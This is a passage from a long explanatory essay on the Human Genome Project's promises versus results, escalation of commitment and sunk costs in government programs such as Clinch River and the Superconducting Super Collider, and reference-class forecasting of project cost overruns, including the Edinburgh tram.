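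The "complete" sequence of 2003 still had gaps. It met the standard Collins had set in 1999 of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, according to NHGRI. It left out long, repetitive stretches, such as those around the middle of chromosomes, because the short fragments that machines could read there looked too alike to put in order. NHGRI's *2003* acknowledges that some areas were difficult or impossible to sequence with the technology of the time.

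Using machines that could read much longer DNA fragments, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first human sequence without gaps in 2022, adding about 8 percent of the genome. It finished the Y chromosome in 2023. Calling the sequence complete in 2003 was generous, but it was not milestone inflation, because the project's leaders had set the accuracy standard in advance and disclosed the gaps.

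### Why the sequencing date was realistic

In 1990, nobody could be sure that the project would finish on time. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian from about 2000, admits that there had been very little reason for confidence, because the technology could not yet handle so much DNA. But the basic method, which Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s, worked. A technician copies a piece of DNA many times, using chemicals that stop each copy at a known letter, and then sorts the copies by length to reveal the order of the letters. The project used this method to the end and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper, whereas the engineers of the nuclear aircraft needed a reactor unlike any that existed.

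Progress was also easy to count. By 2000 the project's laboratories could together read 1,000 letters a second. Collins joked, according to Harvard Magazine (2001), that twenty years earlier a thousand letters had been about enough for a PhD. At that rate, one pass through the genome takes

3,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 3,000,000 seconds ≈ 35 days

The actual sequencing took much longer, because laboratories had to read each stretch several times to catch errors and fit the fragments together. But managers could compare their speed with the amount of DNA left to sequence and see well in advance whether they would be late. The work was also easy to divide among laboratories. If one fell behind, the others could carry on, whereas one faulty step in a chemical plant can stop all the rest.

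The $3 billion budget came to about a dollar per letter of the genome and also had to cover the maps and the work on other organisms, so the project depended on sequencing becoming cheaper. New machines lowered the cost, and competition from a private company, Celera Genomics, pushed the public laboratories to work faster. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) puts the fall in cost between 1999 and 2009 at about 14,000-fold, though most of that came after the project ended.

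### Promises about medicine

In his 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. He learns that he has 2.5 times the average risk of heart disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45, and John decides to quit smoking because of the results.

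Collins presented this scenario as hypothetical and warned that new drugs would generally need many more years of research. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replied that the scenario was optimistic and that there was little investment in the studies it would require.

The biggest promises came on 26 June 2000, when President Clinton announced the first draft of the sequence with Collins and Celera's president, Craig Venter. The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000) records what they said. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) quotes another forecast that Collins made that year.

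| Speaker | Date | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | May 1999 | Genetic tests that guide prevention and prescriptions in an ordinary doctor's office | 2010 |
| Clinton | June 2000 | To "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" | No date |
| Venter | June 2000 | "At least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero | "During our lifetimes" |
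| Collins | 2000 | "A complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" | "Perhaps" 2015–2020 |
| Collins, McKusick and Jegalian | About 2000 | Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 |

The project's baseline covered only the sequence and included none of these promises. The promises still mattered because better health was the public's main reason to care about the sequence. Collins later wrote that Clinton had wisely avoided a timetable, but without one it is hard to say when Clinton's promise would count as broken.

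### Many genes with small effects

The sequence alone does not show which differences between people cause disease. To find them, researchers use genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease and look for genetic variants that are more common in those who have it. Researchers hoped that a fairly small number of variants would explain much of the risk. For diabetes, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, and perhaps more. By 2024 the count had reached 862, according to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024).

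In *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, Sturdy (2025) traces how this hope faded in Britain. In 2007 a consortium of more than 50 research groups reported on seven common diseases. It found 24 places in the genome with strong statistical links to higher risk, but their effects were too small to usefully predict who would fall ill. Researchers then wondered whether rarer variants had larger effects. A second project, UK10K, began looking for such variants in 2010 and reported in 2015 that it had found no evidence of them in the traits it studied.

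John's imaginary results show why the size of the effect matters. Collins gave him a 23 percent lifetime risk of colon cancer, four times the average, so the average must be about 6 percent. Suppose instead that John carries a variant that raises his risk by 20 percent, which is closer to what association studies typically find. His risk is then

6% × 1.2 = 7.2%

Among 1,000 people with this variant, 72 would get colon cancer instead of 60. A doctor would have little reason to treat any of them differently from other patients. At four times the average risk, about 230 would get it, which could justify earlier and more frequent screening.

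Researchers can add up the effects of many variants into a polygenic risk score, which separates people by risk somewhat better than single variants do. Sturdy reports that most experts still consider the medical value of such scores low. Joyner and Paneth point out that for heart disease, the scores add little to the risk estimates doctors already use.

Finding a gene is also only the start of making a drug. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, states that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic finding to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years from the finding to approval. At that pace, a drug based on a 2007 discovery would reach patients around 2028.

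### The record since 2010

In 2010 Collins reproduced a slide of six predictions he had made for that year and judged that, with some caveats, all had come true. The predictions were modest compared with John's visit to the doctor. He had predicted tests for a dozen conditions, for example, and ways to reduce the risk of several. Two of the six concerned discrimination law and unequal access rather than medical progress. Collins also conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". That June the *New York Times* ran a retrospective headlined "A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures".

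Twenty years later, Joyner and Paneth checked the 1999 lecture's forecasts against the evidence. Nobody had found a new gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold, while smoking raises it at least twentyfold. A review of 18 studies did not support the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risks. Trials of genetic testing to set the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, showed no benefit.

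They also found no effect of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. This test is harsh, since drugs that take two decades to develop could hardly have changed national statistics by 2019. But the objections about prediction and behaviour don't depend on how much time has passed.

People with rare diseases have gained the most. Scientists knew of just over 900 disease genes in 2001 and had identified the molecular basis of more than 7,500 inherited conditions by 2026, according to the geneticist Xie Xiaoliang in People's Daily's *人类基因组序列草图发表25年 这本生命“天书”有什么奥妙* (2026). The two figures count slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large increase. A British study described by Sturdy found a genetic diagnosis for about 40 percent of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders. Most rare diseases still have no treatment that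 clearly improves on what came before. Cheap sequencing also made possible a blood test that detects chromosome disorders before birth, which more than 100 million pregnant women have used, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

The record in cancer is mixed. Imatinib, approved in 2001, works very well against one kind of leukaemia, but scientists had identified the faulty gene behind that cancer before the project began. Doctors now choose some cancer treatments based on the tumour's mutations. Sturdy finds large gains for a few cancers but a limited effect overall. Joyner and Paneth cite a randomized trial in which treatment chosen this way did no better than conventional care.

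The research behind PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of cholesterol drugs, began with families who had inherited very high cholesterol. Researchers traced some cases to the PCSK9 gene in 2003, and regulators approved the first drugs in 2015. Joyner and Paneth correctly object that the clue came from rare families and not from association studies, but the project's maps and sequence made family searches much easier too. Collins estimated that finding the cystic fibrosis gene had taken years and $50 million by 1989, and that by 2010 a good graduate student could have done it in a few days.

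Association studies contributed more to the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. Scientists had known for decades which gene was faulty. In 2007 and 2008, association studies pointed to another gene, BCL11A, which helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin after birth. The treatment, Casgevy, edits a patient's own blood stem cells so that they make fetal haemoglobin again. British and American regulators approved it in late 2023, after 29 of 31 patients in the main trial went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. It costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States and requires chemotherapy.

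Individual successes can't show whether genetics improves drug development in general. Minikel and colleagues examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. When genetic evidence linked the target to the disease, a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from its first human trial to approval. Since about one program in ten normally succeeds, this suggests that roughly one in four would succeed with genetic support. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, a 2026 reanalysis with more genetic data, found a ratio of 2.76.

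Researchers found most of the genetic links only after the drug programs had started, so these figures don't directly show what happens when a company begins with a gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, did find that the advantage held for later trials, but only for diseases caused by a single gene. Most genetic links have not yet led to an approved drug. Of 645 diabetes genes that association studies added after 2020, only two were targets of approved drugs.

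### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts about a technology change what people do before anyone knows whether it will work. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. If scientists promise that a method will find the genes behind common diseases, a government may fund it and set targets, and hospitals and companies may prepare to use the results. The scientists then have to deliver what they had at first only hoped to achieve.

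Brown and Michael (2003) stressed in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations give a technology momentum before it has proved its practical value. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to establish the field. Nerlich (2017) explains the field's central idea, which is that a picture of the future can lead people to act in ways that help bring it about, for instance by investing.

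Sturdy applies this idea to England. In 2003 the government expanded its genetics laboratories to handle the tests it expected from research on common diseases. UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' DNA and health records, began recruiting in 2005. When the association studies produced disappointing results, the government changed its promise and kept investing. It launched the 100,000 Genomes Project in 2012 with an initial £100 million, promising better care for cancer and rare diseases. Ministers also expected genomics to create jobs.

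This could happen without anyone lying because, as with the Shuttle's mission forecasts, each group could plan in good faith around what another group hoped to achieve. The investment was not wasted, since Minikel and colleagues used UK Biobank data as part of their evidence. But expectations can stay high even after much disappointment. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) found consistently positive coverage of gene therapy in 176 British and American newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, despite the therapies' very high prices and doubts about how long their effects last.

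### Wrong or early?

Collins has since moved the date for the promised medical benefits, predicting with Denny in *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) that much larger studies, AI and routine sequencing would continue to transform health care over the coming decade. He had argued in 2010 that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones, which is often true but could be said in defense of any missed deadline.

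A promise was early if its results are arriving in roughly the expected way but more slowly, and wrong if they can't arrive that way at all. The promise of predicting common diseases from a few genes was wrong because it depended on variants with large effects, and bigger studies have mostly found more variants with small effects. Polygenic scores might still prove useful, and randomized trials could test this by comparing the health of people who learn their scores with that of people who don't.

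The promise of new treatments seems to have been premature, at least for rare diseases and some cancers. Given the 21-year average, many drugs based on the first association studies are probably not due yet, and genetic evidence seems to improve a drug's chances of success. It is too soon to tell whether the promise will be met for common diseases. It would help to count the newly approved drugs that started from a genetic discovery, excluding those whose genetic support was found later, and to check whether patients do better on them than on older drugs. If both the count and the benefit are still small in the mid-2030s, delay will no longer be a good explanation for the missed promise.

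## Why failing programs continue, and what ends them

Governments kept funding research on the genetics of common diseases after its first medical promises failed, and some of that money was well spent. Other programs keep their funding for years after there is no longer a good case for them. In experiments, people often put more resources into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Jobs and votes probably matter at least as much in keeping failing government programs funded.

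### Good money after bad

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play an executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. The students then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students gave their chosen division an average of 64.8 percent of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0 percent if it had done well. The pattern was weaker among students who had not made the first decision, and Staw inferred that people were trying to justify their earlier choice.

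Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Armstrong and colleagues gave 365 students similar decisions about advertising and product design. Averaged over seven comparisons, the students put 54 percent of the money back after bad results and 55 percent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used Staw's own scenario and also analyzed 365 people. Their participants gave a division more when it was doing well, whether or not they had chosen it. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found "partial support" for Staw. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that Staw's students had too little information to work out which division was the better investment, so backing the weaker one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

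Better evidence shows that past spending itself affects people's decisions to continue. Economists call money that no later decision can recover a sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that was developing an airplane invisible to radar. With the $10 million project 90 percent complete, a competitor starts selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would still pay to finish. When the company had spent nothing and could start developing such an airplane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 students would go ahead. In a follow-up, students whose imagined company had already invested put the airplane's chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those whose company had not.

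Arkes and Blumer found the sunk-cost effect with real money too. They gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with discounts used about 3.3, though the difference faded in the second half. On a question about two ski trips, about a third of students chose the one they expected to enjoy less because it had cost more, even in an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term.

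The airplane result probably overstates the effect of past spending. Conlon and Garland (1993) objected that it mixes the money spent with how close the project is to completion, and people may just like to finish things. Students may also have doubted that $1 million could buy a decent airplane. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the price of the new airplane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But starting then cost ten times as much as finishing, which gave students a good reason to refuse.

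Across about 100 results published between 1976 and 2013, the average sunk-cost effect is roughly half a standard deviation, which means that the typical person who has already invested is more willing to continue than about two thirds of people who haven't. The effect is slightly smaller for decisions about continuing a project, and it varies widely between studies.

Experiments on students make it plausible that sunk costs sway governments, but they don't show by how much. The students had no jobs to lose or voters to face, and a legislature has auditors and hundreds of members, many of whom took no part in the original decision. Politicians do use sunk costs as an argument. In 1981 Senator Denton of Alabama said that ending a canal project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", though the canal ran through his state, so he had other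 reasons to want it. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to exploit the effect by getting "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge a plant's licence.

### Jobs come before the evidence

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Cohen, Noll and colleagues offered a political explanation that doesn't assume anyone reasoned badly. They studied six American programs to commercialize new technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. Cohen confirmed in a 1991 newspaper interview (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only the satellites had been worth their cost.

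At the start, a program's benefits are still only promises and it employs few people, so legislators can still argue about whether it is worthwhile. According to The American Prospect, Cohen and Noll thought costs and benefits matter most politically at this stage. Construction then brings contracts, which managers have good reason to spread over many districts. Serious technical evidence also tends to arrive during construction, because engineers learn most by building. By then, cancelling the program would eliminate jobs, while each taxpayer would save only a little.

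Six programs are a small sample, and a program with a constituency can still be canceled. Congress ended the supersonic airliner program in 1971 even though Boeing and its suppliers had thousands of people working on it.

### Clinch River

A breeder reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, making more fuel than it uses. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by the end of the century and feared that uranium would run short. It proposed a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that President Nixon cared more about the political win from a big science project than about its economics.

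| Date | Stage | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Early proposal | $400 million |
| 1972–73 | Authorized, with electric utilities as partners | $699 million |
| 1974 | Detailed design | About $1.7 billion |
| September 1982 | Site clearing begins | $3.4 billion |
| December 1982 | Last full review | $3.6 billion, without plutonium fuel |

The $400 million figure comes from the Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, which opposed the project, and the last figure is from GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982). Consumer prices more than doubled between 1972 and 1982, so the authorized estimate also roughly doubled in real terms. RAND found about the same error in early estimates for new chemical plants, so the low estimate could have been an honest mistake. But there had been a warning, because the cost of the breeder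 program's main test facility had risen from $87 million to $933 million by 1975, according to the critics Cochran, Speth and Tamplin.

The utilities had promised about $250 million and refused to pay more. That was over a third of the authorized cost but only 7 percent of the final estimate. The government bore nearly all of the overrun, so the industry partners had little reason to want the project stopped.

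President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1977, mainly because he feared that trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons. Congress kept paying for design work and components, so contractors kept working even though nobody had broken ground. Meanwhile, the original rationale for the project was disappearing. Electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had forecast, and the Heritage Foundation noted that estimated American uranium reserves had doubled. President Reagan revived the project in 1981. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader, defended it, and it survived in the Senate that year by two votes.

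Stopping the Clinch breeder reactor project also became more expensive. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) put the cost at $152 million to $350 million in 1979 and reported an official range of $248 million to $422 million for September 1981.

In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor. Environmentalists had opposed the reactor for years, but by then conservatives who disliked the subsidy had joined them. Congress had also asked for a plan to raise more private money, but the plan it received left taxpayers with most of the risk. The government had spent more than $1.5 billion and never built the reactor.

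### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists wanted it mainly to find the Higgs boson, a particle connected with the origin of mass. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.25 billion in 1991 after engineers redesigned the magnets, and about $11 billion in 1993. Congress ended the project that October, after it had cost about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

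Rising cost doesn't fully explain the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation, since the International Space Station's cost had also grown severalfold. On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives kept the station by a single vote. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the collider.

The collider had weaker support abroad than the space station, which had European, Canadian and Japanese partners and which Russia was about to join. The Department of Energy had told Congress to expect about $1.7 billion from other countries, but India's pledge of $50 million was one of the few firm offers, and Japan never committed. The Reagan administration had presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it.

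Support at home had shrunk as well. About half the states had hoped to host the collider, and most lost interest when Texas won in 1988. The end of the Cold War weakened the argument from national prestige. Noll observed that large changes in national security priorities have affected federal research spending for a decade or more. Many members elected in 1992 had promised to cut the deficit, and some physicists in other fields testified that the money would do more good elsewhere. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), the historians Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb also blame poor management and friction between physicists and engineers from the defence industry.

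None of this was evidence that the collider wouldn't work. In 2012, physicists found the Higgs boson with a less powerful European machine, at an energy the American one could have reached. Congress cancelled a technically promising project, while Clinch River had survived for years after losing its purpose. Both were cancelled before most of the construction money was spent, which fits Cohen and Noll's account.

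### Why insiders rarely call a halt

The people who best understand a program's problems often have the most to lose by reporting that it should end. An engineer who has spent fifteen years on sodium-cooled reactors, for example, has few other potential employers. The Cato Institute notes that supporters of government technology programs may also be reluctant to allow many failures, because opponents can present each one as proof that the whole program has failed.

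Even an unbiased insider can stay hopeful for a long time. Suppose that an approach either can't work or has a 20 percent chance of succeeding each year. An outsider starts out 50 percent sure that it can work, and an insider 90 percent sure. If it can work, the chance of five years without success is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

After five such years, the outsider should be

(0.5 × 0.33) ÷ (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5) ≈ 25 percent

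sure that it can work. The same calculation leaves the insider 75 percent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and unless they agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, neither can easily persuade the other. Sometimes the insider is right, as at the National Ignition Facility, which reached its goal ten years late.

### When finishing is the right choice

Sunk costs should not affect a decision, but they often come with a good reason to continue, which is that less remains to be paid. Finishing makes sense if

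expected benefit + cost of stopping > remaining cost

Suppose a government approves a telescope for $1 billion, expecting benefits worth $1.5 billion. By the time it has spent $1.4 billion, the expected total cost has risen to $2 billion. Nobody would have approved the telescope at that price. But finishing it costs another $0.6 billion and brings $1.5 billion in benefits, so the government should finish. Its net loss will be $0.5 billion, compared with $1.4 billion if it stops.

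The answer depends on the $0.6 billion estimate being right. If the government spends that money and then learns that it needs another $0.6 billion, the same calculation favors continuing, and this could happen every year indefinitely. If the estimated remaining cost hardly falls as money is spent, or the completion date keeps getting later, as ITER's has, there is reason to distrust the next estimate.

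Clinch River failed the test in 1982 even on its official estimate. With about $1.2 billion spent, $2.4 billion remained. The plant would have produced about 350 megawatts. If it ran 70 percent of the time and sold electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, it would have earned

350 × 8,760 × 0.7 × $50 ≈ $107 million a year

Discounted at 10 percent over 30 years, that is worth about $1 billion, ignoring running costs and the wait before opening. Avoiding the cost of stopping adds at most $0.4 billion. The knowledge gained would have had to be worth another $1 billion, but uranium was cheap and utilities did not need breeders.

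### Rules for stopping

Companies and governments have tried to decide in advance when a project should end. One method is to use stage gates, where managers release money in portions and review the project before each one. These reviews help only if the reviewers are willing to stop the project. The Fifth Generation project's managers, for instance, never used the breaks between stages to reconsider logic programming.

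Since 1982, under rules known as Nunn–McCurdy, the US Defense Department has had to report to Congress any large increase in a weapons program's unit cost. Under the current rules, the department must end a program with a critical increase unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and meets several other conditions. Secretaries have usually certified such programs. In 2024 the department kept the Sentinel missile after its estimated cost rose by 81 percent, to about $141 billion. The rules force officials to defend overruns in public. They may also discourage some overruns, but that effect is hard to measure.

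Independent review takes the decision away from the people who made the original choice. Dunegan tested this in a working organization instead of on students and found support for it under some conditions. New presidents are roughly comparable to independent reviewers. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft two months after taking office, and Carter turned against Clinch River in his first months. They had no earlier decision to justify, but they also had no political debt to the programs' supporters. Reviewers also need authority and time, and those who carried out the many short reviews of the nuclear aircraft had little of either.

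An expiry date reverses the burden of proof, since supporters must win a new vote to continue. The Fifth Generation project's fixed term ended it, only a year late. No controlled comparison shows whether large programs with expiry dates waste less money. A strict date can also end a program shortly before it succeeds, so counting only the failures that a rule stops would make almost any strict rule look good. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with failing projects and abandoning promising ones too early affect managers' later decisions differently.

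The most direct experimental evidence concerns individuals. In three experiments, one on a standard investment problem and two based on poker, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had some participants plan in advance to think carefully at a particular critical moment. Those participants were less likely to stick with a failing course. Officials could do something similar by writing down, before the money is spent, which test result by which date would lead them to stop a program. The experiments don't show whether officials would keep to that plan once thousands of jobs depended on the decision.

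## Forecasting from the record of past projects

Sponsors who distrust an estimate can check it against how similar projects turned out. One way to do this is reference-class forecasting, which corrects a new estimate using the spread of overruns among comparable past projects. British transport planners have used it since 2004. It is much harder to apply to a program with no close precedent.

### How far projects overrun

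*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with their budgets at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. The projects were in 20 countries, were completed between 1927 and 1998, and were worth about $90 billion in total.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
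|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the budget in 86 percent of the projects, and estimates showed no sign of improving over 70 years. The sample was not random, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues took every project they could find data on, 343 in all, and dropped 85 with poor data. They argued that relying on available data probably makes overruns look smaller than they are, since managers of badly run projects have good reason to keep their figures private.

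*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a later database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. This is a strict test, because it doesn't distinguish projects that went slightly over budget from those that failed badly. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, because many project owners supply data only on condition that it stays confidential.

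### Why the average misleads

Cost overruns are fat-tailed, which means that extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Information technology projects are a good example. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data they overran by 73 percent on average, but only 18 percent of them overran by more than half, and those averaged 447 percent. That small group contributes

0.18 × 447 ≈ 80 percentage points

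to the average. This is more than the whole 73, so the other projects must have finished slightly under budget on average. A manager who added 73 percent to the budget would usually have far too much money, and occasionally far too little.

A finance ministry paying for hundreds of projects can still use the average, because the money left over from most of them covers the worst overruns. Someone responsible for a single project needs to know the chance of exceeding a given budget. That chance depends partly on the extreme cases, which planners are often tempted to leave out as freak events. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that 6 percent of 63 light-rail projects overran by at least 143 percent. Such overruns typically came from several problems together rather than from one catastrophe.

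### The method step by step

1. Choose a reference class of similar completed projects, preferably at least 20 or 30.
2. Work out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and arrange the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Decide what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the new estimate as an "uplift".

A sponsor who accepts a 20 percent risk therefore takes the overrun that 80 percent of past projects stayed within, and calculates

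budget = base estimate × (1 + uplift)

Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure, which Brown, Lux and Cowan, in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, describe, also makes some use of the planner's own judgement. Suppose that the class averages a 40 percent overrun, a planner expects 10 percent, and the correlation between such predictions and the results is 0.3. The corrected forecast is

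40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 31 percent

The British guidance of 2004 started from the full uplift instead, and its authors advised planners to reduce it only on firm empirical evidence.

### The Edinburgh tram

The guidance based its rail uplifts on 46 past projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of the method. In October 2004 the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, including a £64 million contingency, so the base estimate was about £255 million. Arup calculated the first two budgets below, and the others use the same arithmetic.

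| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift | Budget for Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 20% | 57% | £400 million |
| 10% | 68% | £428 million |
| 5% | 80% | £459 million |

Edinburgh's tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million. Brown and colleagues convert this to £628 million in 2004 prices and compare it with Arup's forecast, but the two figures cover different routes.

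The business case of December 2007 allows a fairer comparison. It covered a line from the airport to Newhaven, with a base estimate of £449 million and a total of £498 million. A 57 percent uplift on the base estimate would have given a budget of about £705 million. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, a public inquiry later put the true cost at £835.7 million, even though the line stopped short of Newhaven. The uplifted budget would have been too low, but much closer to the true cost than the official one. A single overrun doesn't discredit the method, because one project in five should exceed a budget set at 20 percent risk.

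The planners had moved away from the method by then. In 2005 they classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", which carried a maximum uplift of 44 percent instead of 66 percent. That category was based on data from three road projects. They then cut the uplift to 24 percent, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 they dropped the uplift and relied on their own risk analysis. By 2007 they were 90 percent confident that a 15 percent allowance would be enough, although past rail projects indicated that this level of confidence required 68 percent.

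The total barely changed during these revisions, from £484 million in 2005 to £498 million in 2007, because cuts to the allowance offset most of the rise in the base estimate, from roughly £390 million to £449 million. The Herald reported that the inquiry criticized the tram company for not following the guidance on optimism bias. When Edinburgh later extended the line to Newhaven, the business case included £50 million for optimism bias, and the extension opened in 2023 within its £207 million budget.

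### Does the method improve forecasts?

Most published tests favor reference-class forecasting, but many are small. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better afterwards. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method beat two standard techniques, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement and blamed the politics surrounding the estimates.

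The most striking result comes from Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, who compared 107 major projects. The average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after Britain introduced the method. That is valuable to a finance ministry, but it doesn't show that planners got better at telling which projects would go wrong. Raising every budget by 31 percent would have had the same effect, since

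1.38 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.05

*Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (Sing, Kazeem and colleagues, 2026), a study from Hong Kong, compares the method with a conventional risk analysis on 33 completed projects. The average error was −1.25 percent for reference-class budgets set at 30 percent risk, −7.53 percent for those set at 20 percent risk, and −17.16 percent for the risk analysis. The negative signs probably mean that the budgets were too high, because the more cautious reference-class budget has the larger negative error. If so, the method helped here by removing excess padding rather than optimism. It was more accurate than the risk analysis in only 18 of the 33 projects, so its advantage on any one project was modest.

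Sponsors can also manipulate the method. A sponsor who expects a 57 percent uplift can submit a base estimate 36 percent lower and end up with the same budget as before the uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this kind of behavior.

### The dispute over error and lying

An uplift corrects a low estimate whether the planners were mistaken or dishonest. But a government that wants better initial estimates needs to know which they were, because training won't help if planners already know the true cost.

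Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that strategic misrepresentation best explained low cost estimates. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters gain experience. They also doubted that a whole profession could stay overoptimistic for 70 years. They did not claim final proof, and knew of only one researcher, Martin Wachs, who had persuaded American planners to talk about misrepresentation. Many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner later told Flyvbjerg and other interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs."

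The interviews are better evidence of lying than the statistics are, although they can't show how common it is. Honest estimates can also be too low decade after decade, because of the optimizer's curse and because engineers leave out equipment they don't yet know they will need.

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study, calling its conclusions "fake news". They objected that its sample was unrepresentative and that measuring from the decision to build, rather than from when the contract is signed, inflates overruns. They also argued that error and lying are not the only possible explanations, and attributed overruns mainly to complexity and to changes in what a project includes.

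Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the contract price is the right baseline for judging a contractor, while the earlier budget shows whether decision makers were well informed. They are right, and a program's promises to its funders should be judged the same way. They also pointed out that they had discussed the sample's bias in 2002, and that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95 percent of them, even when measured from the contract price.

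Another Australian study, by the Grattan Institute, found overruns in only 34 percent of the projects in a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that its researchers had removed 56 extreme cases. The average overrun was still 24 percent.

The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that projects change, but say the root cause is that planners keep underestimating how much they will change. This makes their theory difficult to disprove, since they can attribute almost any foreseeable problem to bias. They also changed their position, rejecting optimism as a primary cause in 2002 but treating both psychological and political bias as root causes by 2018.

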